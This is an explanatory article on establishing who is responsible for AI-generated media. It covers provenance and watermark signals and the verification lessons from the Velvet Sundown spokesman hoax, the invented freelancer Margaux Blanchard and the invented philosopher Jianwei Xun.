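# Layered impersonation: establishing who is responsible for AI-generated media

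## What attribution means when media can be synthetic

Attributing a piece of media is, at its simplest, "the act of determining who is responsible" for it (Pamment and Smith, 2022, *Attributing Information Influence Operations*). Newspapers do this when a stranger sends them a recording, and social media platforms do it when they take down networks of fake accounts. Pamment and Smith use "attribution" only for a methodical process of gathering and assessing evidence, because anyone can assign blame without evidence.

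Generative AI is software that produces images, sound, video or text on request, and media made with it is called synthetic. Before asking who is responsible for a piece of media, people now have to ask whether it records anything that happened. Finding out that a clip is synthetic does little to establish who is behind it, and someone can add a second deception by falsely claiming to have made the clip or to speak for whoever did.

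### Five questions about one clip

In an invented case, two days before a town council votes on a bypass, an account named Bypass Watch posts a forty-second video in which the mayor tells a builder that the vote is already settled. The mayor denies everything. The next morning, a man who gives his name as Pete emails the local paper, saying he made the video with an AI tool to show how gullible people are. He attaches a screenshot of the prompt he typed into the tool and a photograph of himself at his desk.

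Before the paper can print that a local man faked the mayor, it has five things to find out:

1. Is the video synthetic?
2. Which tool made it?
3. Who operated the tool?
4. Who put the video into circulation?
5. Is Pete telling the truth?

Suppose the editor uploads the video to a public checker, which finds an invisible mark that one company's video generator adds to its output. The editor now knows that this company's AI made or altered at least part of the video, but not who typed the prompt. OpenAI warns users of its own checking tool that a positive result does not identify who created the content or why. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes detection, which means deciding whether a given AI service generated the content, from attribution, which means inferring which of the service's users did. The commercial systems it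 describes put the same mark in everything they generate, so a match cannot show which user was responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) makes the same point about model fingerprinting, which identifies an AI model by persistent signals in its workings. When many customers share one model, fingerprinting cannot tell their accounts apart.

The company that runs the generator can often go further, because it keeps account records. According to OpenAI's report on government requests in the second half of 2025, a subpoena can cover an account holder's name, email address, payment information and transaction history, and a search warrant can cover the text and files the user submitted and received. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US federal warrant of this sort, which investigators of child-abuse sites used to try to identify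 a ChatGPT user. A local newspaper cannot serve a warrant, and even the records identify only an account, which two people may share or someone may have opened under a false name. A person who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer leaves no such account records.

Suppose the paper does learn who operated the tool. That person may have made the video for six friends, one of whom passed it on. Bypass Watch may be the operator's account, or it may belong to someone who found the video in a group chat and believed it. Conversely, the platform might know exactly who runs Bypass Watch but not where the video came from. Pamment and Smith regard this as a basic difficulty of attributing influence campaigns, because the campaigns take place in public debate, where it is hard to separate the originator of a story from the people who amplify it and add to it.

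Pete answers all five questions in his email, which makes it attractive to a reporter on a deadline, but none of the checks so far has tested his account. He may have seen the video like everyone else, guessed the tool and produced the screenshot afterwards. He could be right that the video is AI-made, and even about which tool made it, without having been involved. In the summer of 2025, a man using the name Andrew Frelon gave interviews on behalf of the Velvet Sundown, a band at the centre of a row over AI-made music. The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025) recounts that the band denied any link to him and that he then admitted the hoax.

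### Maker, publisher and claimant

Attribution involves three roles. The maker produced the media, the publisher put it into circulation, and the claimant says they are behind it. One person can fill all three, as when an artist posts and signs her own work. In the bypass case, they may be three strangers. A publisher can be an anonymous account or a newspaper, and the maker is whoever used the tool, not the company that built it.

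Different parties usually hold the evidence about each role. An AI company holds any logs that could lead to the maker, and a platform holds the login records for the publishing account. The claimant supplies his own evidence and chooses what to send.

Pamment and Smith sort the evidence for an attribution into technical traces, behavioural evidence (the habits and methods of known actors) and contextual evidence, such as the content itself, the political setting and the likely motive. Journalists and independent researchers can usually examine the behaviour and the context, but seldom the technical records that would make a case strong. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 research reports on influence operations. Nineteen made their own attribution and 26 cited someone else's, and data held by platforms was the most important source overall. They conclude that most public attributions start with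 a platform, which reaches a finding from records it does not share. Outside researchers then try to reconstruct the case from what they can see. A newsroom that repeats such a finding is trusting the platform, which may be reasonable, but it has not confirmed the finding itself.

### Layered impersonation and its neighbours

Layered impersonation is a deception in which someone bases a false identity or a false claim of authorship on media that is itself synthetic or misrepresented. The bypass affair is an example if Pete is lying.

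*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) uses the term for the full range of highly realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio. A simple deepfake has one layer of deception. A deepfake of the mayor deceives people about what the mayor said, and Pete's email adds a second layer by deceiving them about who made the deepfake. Showing that the video is fake does not expose Pete. It probably helps him, since readers who have just learned that a video is fake are ready to be told who made it.

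A pseudonym hides an author's name but still attributes the work to the person who made it. If the woman who made the video signs it as Wren and answers questions honestly under that name, the public is missing little besides her legal name. A pseudonym misleads people when it comes with an invented career or an institute that lends it authority.

Parody depends on the audience recognizing it as parody. If someone strips a parody of its context and reposts it as news, that publisher, not the maker, has deceived people.

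Pete's impersonation is closest to a false-flag operation, in which one party makes its own act look like the work of another. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes a technical version, in which attackers add or alter a file's signed record or watermark so that the file appears to come from an organisation that had no part in it. A false flag shifts responsibility to someone else, whereas Pete is drawing it to himself. But if he also pretends to work for the mayor's rival, his impersonation becomes a false flag too.

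All of this assumes that the video is fake. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. They argued that this benefit would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, and RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) lists Tesla's lawyers among those who have since tried to exploit it. If the mayor really did say those words to the builder, the denial is a lie, and Pete's false confession to faking the video, with his screenshot as evidence, is about the best support it could get.

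### What the technical signals can answer

Four kinds of signal help people judge media files. Two concern provenance, a file's recorded history: where it came from, which tools changed it and who vouches for that record.

**Signed metadata.** Content Credentials are cryptographically signed provenance records attached to a file, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Each credential consists of a manifest, which is a signed block of statements about the file. Software can detect whether anyone has altered the file or the manifest since the signing. A manifest can show which tool made a file and whether that tool was an AI system, but C2PA states that its core standard does not address the identity of the people or organisations involved. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains in *Frequently Asked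 Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) that a publisher can choose to add an identity statement signed with its own certificate. This helps establish who put a file into circulation if the publisher wants to be known, which Bypass Watch presumably does not. Young and colleagues add that a valid record does not prove that the content is true, because the record's value depends on how far one trusts the signer.

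An **invisible watermark** is a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or text of AI output. A watermark detector is software that looks for it. The best-known watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which OpenAI adopted for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A match is evidence that a file is at least partly synthetic and that a particular company's tools were involved. Finding no watermark proves little, because the file may come from a tool that doesn't add one, or editing may have damaged the signal.

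A watermark could in principle lead to an account as well. Jiang and colleagues propose assigning each user a different string of bits at registration and embedding it in everything that user generates. To trace an image, the company extracts the string and compares it with every string in its database. If the closest match passes a set similarity threshold, the company attributes the image to that user. For unaltered images, the method was right almost every time, even for a service with 100 million users.

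Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, found that a watermark can link an output to an account without carrying an identifier, as long as each account has its own secret key. In their tests of twelve methods with up to sixteen accounts, someone with the detectors and the list of keys traced at least 96% of outputs correctly. They warn that an authority that obtains this access for one investigation and keeps it can continue tracing the same accounts' later output wherever it appears. For one text method, even an outsider without keys could train software on up to 4,000 labelled samples per account and then pick the right account out of sixteen 73% of the time, against about 6% by chance. When all accounts shared a key, accuracy fell to roughly chance. So whether a watermark can help establish who operated the tool depends on whether the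 provider gives each account its own key, but separate keys also make ordinary users easier to track.

**AI classifiers** use statistical traces to estimate the probability that media is AI-generated, without needing a watermark. Some also guess which generator made it. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) explains that many methods assume every generator was known when the classifier was trained, and that existing ways of handling new generators need large collections of images from them. The guess about the generator is therefore weaker evidence than the estimate of whether a file is synthetic, and neither gives any information about the people involved.

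A **disclosure label** is a notice to viewers that AI made or altered what they are seeing. It is usually based on an existing record, and is only as reliable as that record. According to IPTC, TikTok automatically labels uploaded files whose C2PA metadata indicates AI generation.

### The falling cost of supporting evidence

To judge whether Pete is honest, the newspaper has to look at what he sent, because a watermark in the mayor's video would not help. Generative AI has considerably changed the reporter's position in judging such material.

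Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes an anonymous source who posed as an engineer at a delivery company in January 2026. When the journalist Casey Newton asked for proof, the source sent a photograph of an employee badge and an 18-page technical document full of charts and formulas. Newton writes that for most of his career the document would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together. Software can now produce a document like that in minutes and a badge in seconds. Newton checked the badge with Google's Gemini, which identified most or all of it as generated or edited by Google AI. This discredited the badge but did not identify the sender.

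Reporters could once treat detail as weak evidence of good faith, because faking a long technical paper took skill and days of work, which put off anyone without a strong motive. Forgers with a strong motive did the work anyway. Newton recalls the forged documents about George W. Bush's military service that reached American television in 2004, and the 2017 leak in which Russian military intelligence mixed phony emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign with real ones. Now a prankster can match them. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton he guessed that this case was a prank.

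Checking has not become easier at the same rate. Newton needed a former ridesharing engineer to explain why no company would write such a paper, and Mantzarlis points out that working on a fabricated story takes hours away from real leads.

Portraits are no longer reliable evidence either. According to Bullshit Hunting's *A Free OSINT Lesson*, Frelon made several pictures of the Velvet Sundown with ChatGPT, and news outlets published them as the band's own. Having more pieces of evidence is no safeguard. Young and colleagues expect to see compositional deepfakes, in which fabricated items and real events fit together into a persuasive false history. Several documents that agree used to be stronger evidence than one, but if they all come from the same sender, they now amount to a single unsupported statement. Pete could have made his screenshot and desk photograph in the time it took to write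 his email, so they add no support to it.

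## The Velvet Sundown and its false spokesman

In the summer of 2025, a man calling himself Andrew Frelon pretended to speak for the Velvet Sundown. He offered reporters only an X account, a Gmail address and some pictures from ChatGPT, and news outlets quoted him as the band's spokesman for about four days. Journalists later learned his real name, but they have not learned who made the music.

### June and July 2025

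The Velvet Sundown's first album, *Floating on Echoes*, appeared on Spotify on 5 June, and *Dust and Silence* followed on 20 June. The band's "Verified Artist" profile listed Gabe Farrow on vocals, Lennie West on guitar, Milo Rains on bass and synthesizer, and Orion "Rio" Del Mar on percussion. Spotify's Discover Weekly playlists brought the songs to people who had never heard of the group. Mouriquand recounts in *The Velvet Sundown explained* (2025) that some of them searched for background and began asking on Reddit whether the band was genuine.

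They had grounds for doubt. On 28 June Stereogum reported that an earlier version of the Spotify biography included an invented quotation attributed to Billboard. Neither the band nor its members had any social media presence until 27 June, when an Instagram account opened with plainly AI-generated pictures. The account's ownership is uncertain. Bullshit Hunting counts it among the band's own, while The Fader thought it belonged to neither the band nor Frelon. Deezer (2025), a rival streaming service, had announced on 20 June that it would tag albums containing fully AI-generated tracks, and by the end of the month it had tagged the band's albums.

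Frelon found the story on 29 June and noticed that reporters had nobody to contact. He renamed an old X account @Velvet_Sundown and added the band's publicity images. Webworm's *Rolling Stone Gets Hoaxed About a Hoax* reprints his account of what followed. He had ChatGPT write an angry thread accusing journalists of never contacting the band, then tagged reporters who had already covered it, one by one. He expected the accusation to upset them because journalists' ethics codes require them to seek comment. He also insisted that the band never used AI, knowing the claim would enrage people and therefore spread.

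Several outlets added the denial to their stories without contacting him. When others asked for interviews, he moved them to a Gmail address in the band's name and asked each reporter for a deadline. About an hour before each deadline, he sent replies that ChatGPT had mostly drafted, which left little time for further questions.

Meanwhile, whoever ran the Spotify profile had added a link to a different X account, probably on 30 June. On 1 July the owner of that account posted that the band had no other official accounts. By then Frelon's posts had drawn more than a million impressions, and the warning had little effect.

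Frelon, the hoaxer posing as the band's spokesman, took phone calls from two reporters on 2 July. The Washington Post's reporter pressed him about his connection to the band and asked why it had two X accounts. In the podcast episode *The Velvet Sundown* (Chameleon, 2026), Frelon recalls that the reporter wanted the band to confirm his role by email. He promised to arrange this but could not, and he believes that is why the interview came to nothing. He remembers that Rolling Stone's reporter never asked about the two accounts. In that call, Frelon described himself as an "adjunct" member and denied that the band used AI, then gradually conceded that Suno, an AI music generator, had produced some of the songs. Rolling Stone published this as an exclusive admission by the band's spokesperson.

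The next day, the people behind the official accounts disowned him. Blunt's *The Velvet Sundown’s “Spokesperson” Is As Fake As The AI ‘Band’* quotes their statement: "We have no affiliation with this individual." Frelon reposted a copy from his own account, commenting that this was "a huge problem for us", and confessed the same day on the blogging site Medium. On 5 July the official X account posted another statement, which Stereogum reproduced, calling the Velvet Sundown "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction". A third album came out on 14 July.

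| Layer | The claim | The truth | The evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic music | Humans wrote and played everything | AI generated it; the human share is unknown | Deezer's detector, then the official statement of 5 July |
| Invented members | Four named musicians | None of them exists | No independent trace of any of them; the 5 July statement called all characters "original creations" |
| Impostor | Frelon was an adjunct member | He had no connection that anyone has shown | The Spotify profile linked to a different account, whose owner disowned him; he then confessed |
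| Press reports | The band denied using AI, then its spokesman admitted it | Both the denial and the admission came from Frelon | His confession, and the mismatch between the two X accounts |

### What Deezer's label established

Deezer's detector is an AI classifier that the company says can recognise fully AI-generated music from the most prolific generators, such as Suno and Udio, and can be extended to similar tools once it has examples of their output. The notice on the band's albums read, "Some tracks on this album may have been created using artificial intelligence." Deezer was much firmer with the press, and The Independent's *The Velvet Sundown* reports its finding as "100 per cent AI-generated".

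Deezer's own researchers acknowledged that the detector covers only certain tools and that people can get round it (Michigan Public, 2025). These limits are mainly a reason to distrust a missing label. A positive result can also be wrong, as PC Gamer's *Accused of being AI* (2025) conceded. Here, though, it agreed with the strange pictures and the untraceable members, and the people in control of the official account later confirmed it. On the first layer, the label was therefore good evidence even before that confirmation.

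The classifier's result, like any other, did not show who had typed the prompts or was collecting the royalties, so it could not help anyone judge whether Frelon spoke for the band.

### Why reporters believed him

Frelon's account looked more genuine than the official one. He had opened it in March for another project, while the official account was days old and hardly used. His also had more followers and far more activity. Reporters often treat age, followers and activity as signs that an account is genuine. Frelon also answered several reporters by email and spoke to two by phone, while no interview with the official account's owner has surfaced.

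Frelon's confession to Rolling Stone then made him more credible. The reporter had covered Suno extensively and suspected that the band used it. Frelon resisted, gave a little, and resisted again, so the reporter seemed to have extracted the admission. "I intentionally gave ground in order to cover the much bigger lie," Frelon wrote afterwards, referring to his claim that he had anything to do with the band. People tend to trust an admission that harms the person making it, but this one did not harm Frelon because the band wasn't his.

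His central claim was also right. AI had made the music, probably with Suno or a similar tool, and a reporter who checked his claim against Deezer's label would have found that they matched. But a match like this is evidence that a speaker belongs to the band only if a real member would be more likely than an impostor to make the claim. Deezer had flagged the albums by 30 June, and many people online were saying the same thing. Anyone who had read the coverage could have told Rolling Stone that the songs came from Suno, so his statement could not show whether he was a member.

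When the interviewer asked about the band's listening figures, Frelon replied that he was "not running the Spotify backend stuff", as quoted in Stereogum's *AI “Band” The Velvet Sundown Is An “Art Hoax” Created With Suno*. This was a useful hint, because he was denying control of the one thing that could have shown he belonged to the project. He also mentioned the Leeds 13, British art students who fooled the press in 1998 by pretending to spend grant money on a holiday in Spain. He says he meant the reference as a clue.

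### The check that would have exposed him

Bullshit Hunting pointed out two public facts that contradicted the false spokesman. The band's Spotify profile linked to a different X account, and his account dated from March, while the band's other accounts dated from June. A reporter could have found either fact in a minute or two.

Comparing the links worked only after the band added one, around 30 June. A reporter writing on 29 June could still have asked the supposed spokesman to prove control of the band's Spotify page, for instance by adding an agreed word to the biography. Once the link was there, a message from the linked account would also have been proof. Frelon could easily have forged a screenshot but had no way to change a page that someone else ran. The Washington Post's request for an email from the band applied the same test, provided the email came from an address listed on the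 official profile.

The reporter's request for a demonstration matters because Frelon's story could not be disproved as long as he only had to explain it. A few journalists asked him about the two accounts. He told them that the band was a collective whose members took different approaches, and that it was "deeply divided" over his combative style. None of those interviewing him by email pursued the matter.

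TechRadar's *Spotify’s latest breakout band The Velvet Sundown appears to be AI-generated* shows how easily a reporter can apply only half of this test. TechRadar first mistook Frelon's denial for the band's. On 3 July, it heard from someone claiming to represent the band, who complained about impostors. It accepted the message because the band's Spotify biography contained the same information. The biography was good evidence that impostors existed, since only someone with access to the profile could have put the warning there. But it did not show that the sender represented the band, because anyone could have read it and written to TechRadar.

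Even full proof that someone controlled the profile would have shown only that they could be quoted as speaking for the project and were at least close to its publisher, not that they made the music. Spotify told Mouriquand that "licensed third parties" create, own and upload all its tracks, so a distributor, a label or a hired hand could have been involved. Control of the profile would not have revealed a legal name either. When the official account's owner wrote to Rolling Stone asking for a correction, they gave no names and added that the band was "not here to dispel mystery".

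Someone with real control can also mislead. The verified profile had listed four imaginary musicians from the start. The representative who wrote to TechRadar complained of "AI-generated imagery falsely attributed to us", which was true of Frelon's pictures. Tom's Guide's *Spotify AI band controversy* reported a similar message as a claim that all the AI images came from people outside the band. Two days later, the official statement acknowledged that AI had helped to visualise the project.

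### Corrections, and the versions that stayed online

Rolling Stone changed its headline and wrote in a note above the interview that Frelon "now says" he was running a hoax aimed at the media. Tobitt quotes the note in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* (2025). Blunt's *The Velvet Sundown Are An AI ‘Art Hoax’* gained a timestamped update at the top with a link to the new story, so readers reached the correction before the false version. TechRadar kept a dated log of its changes. Tom's Guide added a note that the X account was not the band's but left the article itself unchanged.

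Stereogum published its correction as a separate story, *Spokesman For Fake Band The Velvet Sundown Admits He Is A Fake*, and admitted that Frelon "had us fooled for a minute". Its original article still had no correction in March 2026, so a reader who found it through a search engine would have learned only that a spokesman had confessed.

Some updates still misstated Frelon's connection to the band. Tangermann's Futurism article, *Creator of “Indie Band” Who Insisted It Wasn’t AI-Generated*, called Frelon the project's creator, and still did in January 2026, under a note telling readers that there had been more drama but that the band had now admitted using AI. The note confirmed Frelon's true claim that the band used AI but did not correct his false claim to speak for it. Far Out's *Band facing AI allegations part of elaborate “art hoax”, spokesperson claims* reported his confession, but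 added that he had approached outlets through channels officially affiliated with the band. He had not, and the error obscures the fact that checking whether the channels were official would have exposed him.

Other articles had no correction long afterwards:

- Lewry, in *It's marketing. It's trolling. Is that wrong?*, still presented Frelon as the band's spokesman in April 2026.
- Riverfront Times' *All they are is bots in the wind* still described him as one of the creators in September 2026.
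- PC Gamer's headline still gave "never use AI" as the band's claim in March 2026, although the update below it said, more carefully, that an X account was claiming to represent the band.

Mouriquand's explainer came out on 8 July, five days after the confession, and still quoted Frelon's furious denials as proof that the band had lied. Corrections were slow probably in part because the main point of all these stories, that AI made the music, still held, so an editor could see that the headline was broadly right and move on.

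### Frelon's reasons and the replies

Frelon gave different people different reasons for the hoax. In his confession he called it "a kind of red-teaming of the media & platform ecosystems", using the security industry's term for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. He hoped newsrooms would check more carefully before someone with a dangerous agenda tried the same thing. He told Bullshit Hunting he was doing it "just for the lolz", and told CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, that exploiting the uncertainty was the art. Before the Rolling Stone interview, he had emailed a friend at Webworm for advice on how to "maximize my impact".

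Stereogum objected to the experiment and asked Frelon not to troll people who were trying to do their jobs. Webworm was harder on the journalists, arguing that taking a source on good faith is not enough, even in arts reporting. It also counted Frelon among the people making a murky situation worse.

The weakness Frelon found was real, and the Washington Post's caution shows that a reporter could avoid it under the same deadline pressure. But he tested it poorly. Security testers normally have permission from the organisation they attack and help to clean up afterwards. Frelon had no permission, and he could not recall the false articles once other outlets had copied them. He reported that "the majority of journalists" had gaps in their verification, but did not say how many he dealt with or how many checked. He also held back his answers until just before each deadline to prevent checking.

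### Who has been identified

Frelon is Tim Boucher, an American artist living in Quebec who has worked on safety and policy for web platforms. CBC first interviewed him under his pseudonym, after examining screenshots and speaking to him by video, and later named him. A friend of his backed up the story to CBC's reporter, and Boucher has since discussed the hoax under his own name. Two other writers had heard from him while the hoax was still going on, before he had a successful one to take credit for. He also published screenshots of the fake account's settings and of journalists' messages in its inbox. This is strong evidence that he ran @Velvet_Sundown, and much of it is proof of control, which he could never supply for the band.

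His later statements are less useful. On 17 July, still writing as Frelon, he published a second Medium post claiming that he had made the Velvet Sundown after all, as a commissioned test of whether AI bands could earn money. The post carried a small "satire" tag, and he told CBC's reporter that it was false. In August, in another post tagged as satire, he claimed to be behind Margaux Blanchard, an invented freelance journalist. In December he claimed to be behind Breaking Rust, a successful AI country act.

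CBC concluded that the band's true creator "remains a mystery". Its reporter told the podcast Chameleon he was convinced Boucher was not responsible, but admitted he could not prove it and would not be hugely surprised to be wrong. The host was less sure. Boucher had the skills, and by his own account he had tried to launch an AI band on Spotify a year earlier, with purchased streams. However, no public evidence connects him to the official accounts.

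Boucher, the reporter and several others spent weeks looking for the band's maker. They pursued a possible trace to Italy and a person who had uploaded the band's lyrics to Genius almost as soon as the albums appeared, but neither led anywhere. A man calling himself Atway Saint Mark, who said he ran the website velvetsundown.com, claimed to manage the band from a farm in Vermont. He wrote the reporter long, flowery emails but could not answer any questions. Like Frelon a month or so earlier, he claimed a project whose owners would not come forward, but this time the reporter did not take the claim on trust.

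Some readers have mistaken the impostor, Boucher, for the band's creator. On his website, he collected examples, including a forum thread titled "Creator of AI Band Velvet Sundown revealed" and a TenAsia article that attributed the band's official statement to him. *I'm giving all the profits to real musicians, whose work AI stole* (Borg, 2026) reported that human musicians had formed a tribute band to re-record the songs. When CBC's reporter spoke to Chameleon for its February 2026 episode, he had just written to the official X account again to ask for an interview and had received no reply.

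## Invented authors: Margaux Blanchard and Jianwei Xun

Frelon attached himself to a project that other people had made. In two other cases from 2025, the authors themselves were invented. At least six publications ran articles by a supposed freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, and reviewers praised a book on the manipulation of reality credited to a Hong Kong philosopher called Jianwei Xun. The Italian writer Andrea Colamedici has acknowledged inventing Xun, but nobody has established who was behind Blanchard.

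### How Blanchard got into print

Blanchard's first known articles appeared in April 2025. Business Insider ran two personal essays two days apart, one about remote work and one about having a first child at 45, and the Californian site SFGate ran a feature on Disneyland "superfans". In May, Wired published a piece about couples who married inside Minecraft and other online spaces. Naked Politics, Cone Magazine and Index on Censorship, all based in Britain, also accepted Blanchard's work.

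The pitches suited each outlet closely. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* quotes Wired's management later admitting that Blanchard's pitch had everything the magazine looks for. The writer answered the editor's notes promptly and pleasantly. Wired says first-time contributors should generally get a full fact-check and a second edit from someone senior, but this story got neither.

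Each published article made the next pitch more believable. One editor, who suspects he was among the first targets, asked for samples and received two scholarly papers with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors' names, but he noticed another surname at the top of the pages. He told Tobitt's readers that he might have fallen for the pitch if he had seen Blanchard's later bylines. By August, Blanchard could send editors a link to SFGate instead of altered papers.

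Wired withdrew its story about two weeks after publication, with a note saying only that the article did not meet its standards. Blanchard was still pitching stories to editors in July and August, and a more explicit note in May might have warned them.

### What gave Blanchard away

Jacob Furedi edits Dispatch, which publishes long-form reportage. In early August, Blanchard offered him a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained on real corpses. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT and could not find the town, which does not exist. Blanchard replied that Gravemont did not advertise itself, and claimed to have pieced the story together from interviews and public records requests. This made the lack of evidence part of the story's appeal, so Furedi asked to see the records requests. Blanchard ignored this in the reply and proposed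 a fee of $670.

Furedi alerted the trade publication Press Gazette. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) checked the people Blanchard had quoted. Wired's story featured a Chicago wedding officiant who had supposedly made her name conducting ceremonies on Twitch and Discord, but Tobitt found no trace of her. SFGate's story featured a Disneyland content creator said to have over 100,000 followers, but the first search result for her name was a woman with 230. People whose work depends on an online audience should not be hard to find online, even though many other real people are.

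Another magazine editor found a better test by accident. The editor turned down a vague pitch from Blanchard and invented an example to show what the magazine wanted. Blanchard replied with a reporting plan that included an interview with the invented example.

An editor at Wired became suspicious when Blanchard could not supply enough information for the payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. The editor ran the story through two AI classifiers, and both rated it as probably human. Wired concluded that the story was an AI fabrication only after a closer look at the details and further correspondence. Even a correct result from the classifiers would not have shown whether the story was fabricated, since people can invent interviews without AI and an honest reporter might use AI to tidy up a draft.

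Business Insider took down both essays two and a half hours after Press Gazette raised its doubts, and Cone removed its article the same day. Index on Censorship, SFGate and Naked Politics followed, so all six outlets have now withdrawn Blanchard's work.

### The search for the person behind the byline

Business Insider widened its investigation and removed 38 essays in all. Its editor-in-chief cited concerns about "the authors’ identity or veracity" in a staff memo, which Roush (2025) reproduced in *Business Insider EIC*. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* describes problems with many of the essays. One author mentioned two daughters and a son in one essay, but only "sons" four months later. He had also supplied a family photograph that a different man had already published with an essay in a British newspaper. Detection software did not flag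 the essays as written word for word by AI.

Techdirt's *Business Insider Pulls 40+ Essays After Getting Conned By AI-Using Scammers* (2025) took such findings to mean that Blanchard was probably part of a much larger operation. The evidence for this is thin. At least three of the other bylines also appeared on one advice website for freelance writers, which may connect them to each other but does not connect them to Blanchard. Several people could have used the same tricks independently, and The Daily Beast concluded that the writers' true identities were unknown.

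Little evidence supports Frelon's claim to be Blanchard. Days after Press Gazette's investigation, the owner of an X account in Blanchard's name began protesting their innocence. The owner then argued that freelancers often use pen names, and finally told Tobitt, "my real name is andrew frelon". Frelon's satirical post described an automated system that found or invented trends and pitched stories about them for a "major media client". The woman pictured on the X account looked nothing like the one on the Gmail account that editors had dealt with. A message from that Gmail account would have been much better evidence, but Tobitt mentions none.

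The payments are probably the best remaining lead. Index on Censorship and Naked Politics both paid for their articles, with Naked Politics paying £75, and whoever processed the payments may have the recipient's name or bank details. Tobitt does not report where the money went.

### Jianwei Xun and his translator

*Hypnocracy* reached Italian bookshops on 15 January 2025, according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. It argues that power now works less by suppressing the truth than by multiplying stories until nobody can find a stable point of reference, with Donald Trump and Elon Musk as its main examples. The publisher was Tlon, which Colamedici had co-founded. The book credited him only as its translator, and in the translator's note he praised the text as "something rare".

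Xun was supposedly born in Hong Kong and living in Berlin. His profile on the research-sharing site Academia.edu also listed studies at "Dublin University" and years of advising global institutions. Tlon reprinted the book three times in a month, and Le Figaro interviewed Xun. Cimatti (2025), in *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia*, welcomed a thinker who neither complained about AI nor feared it. The Italian magazine MOW (2025) treated Xun as a media theorist publishing his first book.

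Sabina Minardi, a journalist at the Italian weekly L'Espresso, tried several times to interview Xun. According to a blog post from the business school RSM, his evasiveness and a style that seemed "designed to hypnotise" made her suspicious. L'Espresso revealed the invention on 4 April. The French journal Le Grand Continent, which had printed an essay by Xun, dates its own revelation to the same day in *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie* (2025). It now ran an interview in which "Xun" explained that he was a device Colamedici had created with Claude and ChatGPT. Colamedici therefore confirmed the story at once, but he seems to have done so because a reporter was close to uncovering it.

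He called the project a "narrative performance". According to Tlon's *Hypnocracy* (2025), the project demonstrated the book's thesis by showing how easily a fictitious person can acquire authority.

El País withdrew a March article that had discussed the book. In *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, the paper's report on the exposure, Limón (2025) accused Colamedici of breaking EU law by not disclosing the AI's part, although the AI Act's labelling duties did not yet apply. L'Espresso's director, Emilio Carelli, was more welcoming. He asked whether it mattered that AI had helped to write the book if its ideas were right or had at least started a serious debate. Philosophie magazine was so struck by the book's origin and reception that it bought the French rights, according to the summary of Lacroix's *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire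 pour construire des concepts* (2025).

A critic in Athenaeum Review (2025) found it revealing that learning the book's author was invented disturbed readers more than its claim that nobody can verify anything any more. The critic also noticed that the book relies on the names "Trump" and "Musk" to indicate who is responsible for the situation it describes. The Language Log post *Jianwei Xun* raised the question of who bears moral and legal responsibility for the effects of such a book. For *Hypnocracy*, there is now a named person and a company to ask, but nobody has verifiably accepted responsibility for Blanchard's articles.

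### How to test a confession of authorship

Colamedici's confession is believable mainly because other evidence supports it. He co-founded the publishing house, Tlon, which has confirmed his account, and the book had already named him. Xun's official website now carries the same explanation, which an outsider could not have put there. But Tlon is not an independent source. The foreign publishers would be better ones, because their contracts and accounts should show who licensed the translations and who received the money.

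The division of work between Colamedici and the software is much less certain. *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025), a news agency report in El Austral de Osorno, described Xun as the product of AI, while MOW insisted after the exposure that Colamedici had written the book and AI had only helped. Early drafts and saved chatbot conversations could show which description is more accurate, and would be more reliable than later recollections. Tlon's own page dates the publication to January 2024, a year too early.

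| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and chatbot logs | The claimant worked on the text before publication | AI can produce convincing drafts afterwards, so the dates need to come from someone else's records |
| Contract | Who agreed to supply or license the work | The signature may be an agent's or a false name |
| Payment records | Who received the money | The account may be in a false name, or its owner may not be the writer |
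| Letters and emails with the publisher | The claimant knows what the author and editor discussed in private | Someone may have leaked or shared them |
| A reply from the author's known account | The claimant controls that account now | Accounts can change hands |

City AM's *Mass hallucinations* shows an editor doing this kind of work. Steve Dinneen, who edits City AM's magazine, received a pitch about spying between London fried-chicken shops from a "Joseph Wales", supposedly of Los Angeles. The pitch placed Wales in a restaurant branch that did not exist. Wales's email address contained the Swahili for "I am", and his CV mentioned a Kenyan church council. Dinneen then found a CV with identical wording on a Kenyan jobs site. He wrote to Wales with his findings, got a reply, and eventually spoke by video to a man in Nairobi who gave his name as Wilson Kaharua and admitted using AI to write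 the pitch.

Dinneen had also written to a Chicago marketing agency listed on the CV. Its founder confirmed that Joseph Wales had written for the agency for years, which was part of the career Kaharua described. The email reply and the call connected Kaharua to the account that had sent the pitch. None of this proved the rest of his life story, and Dinneen had paid him £20 for the interview. Dinneen was inclined to believe most of the story but thought there was "no way to be sure".

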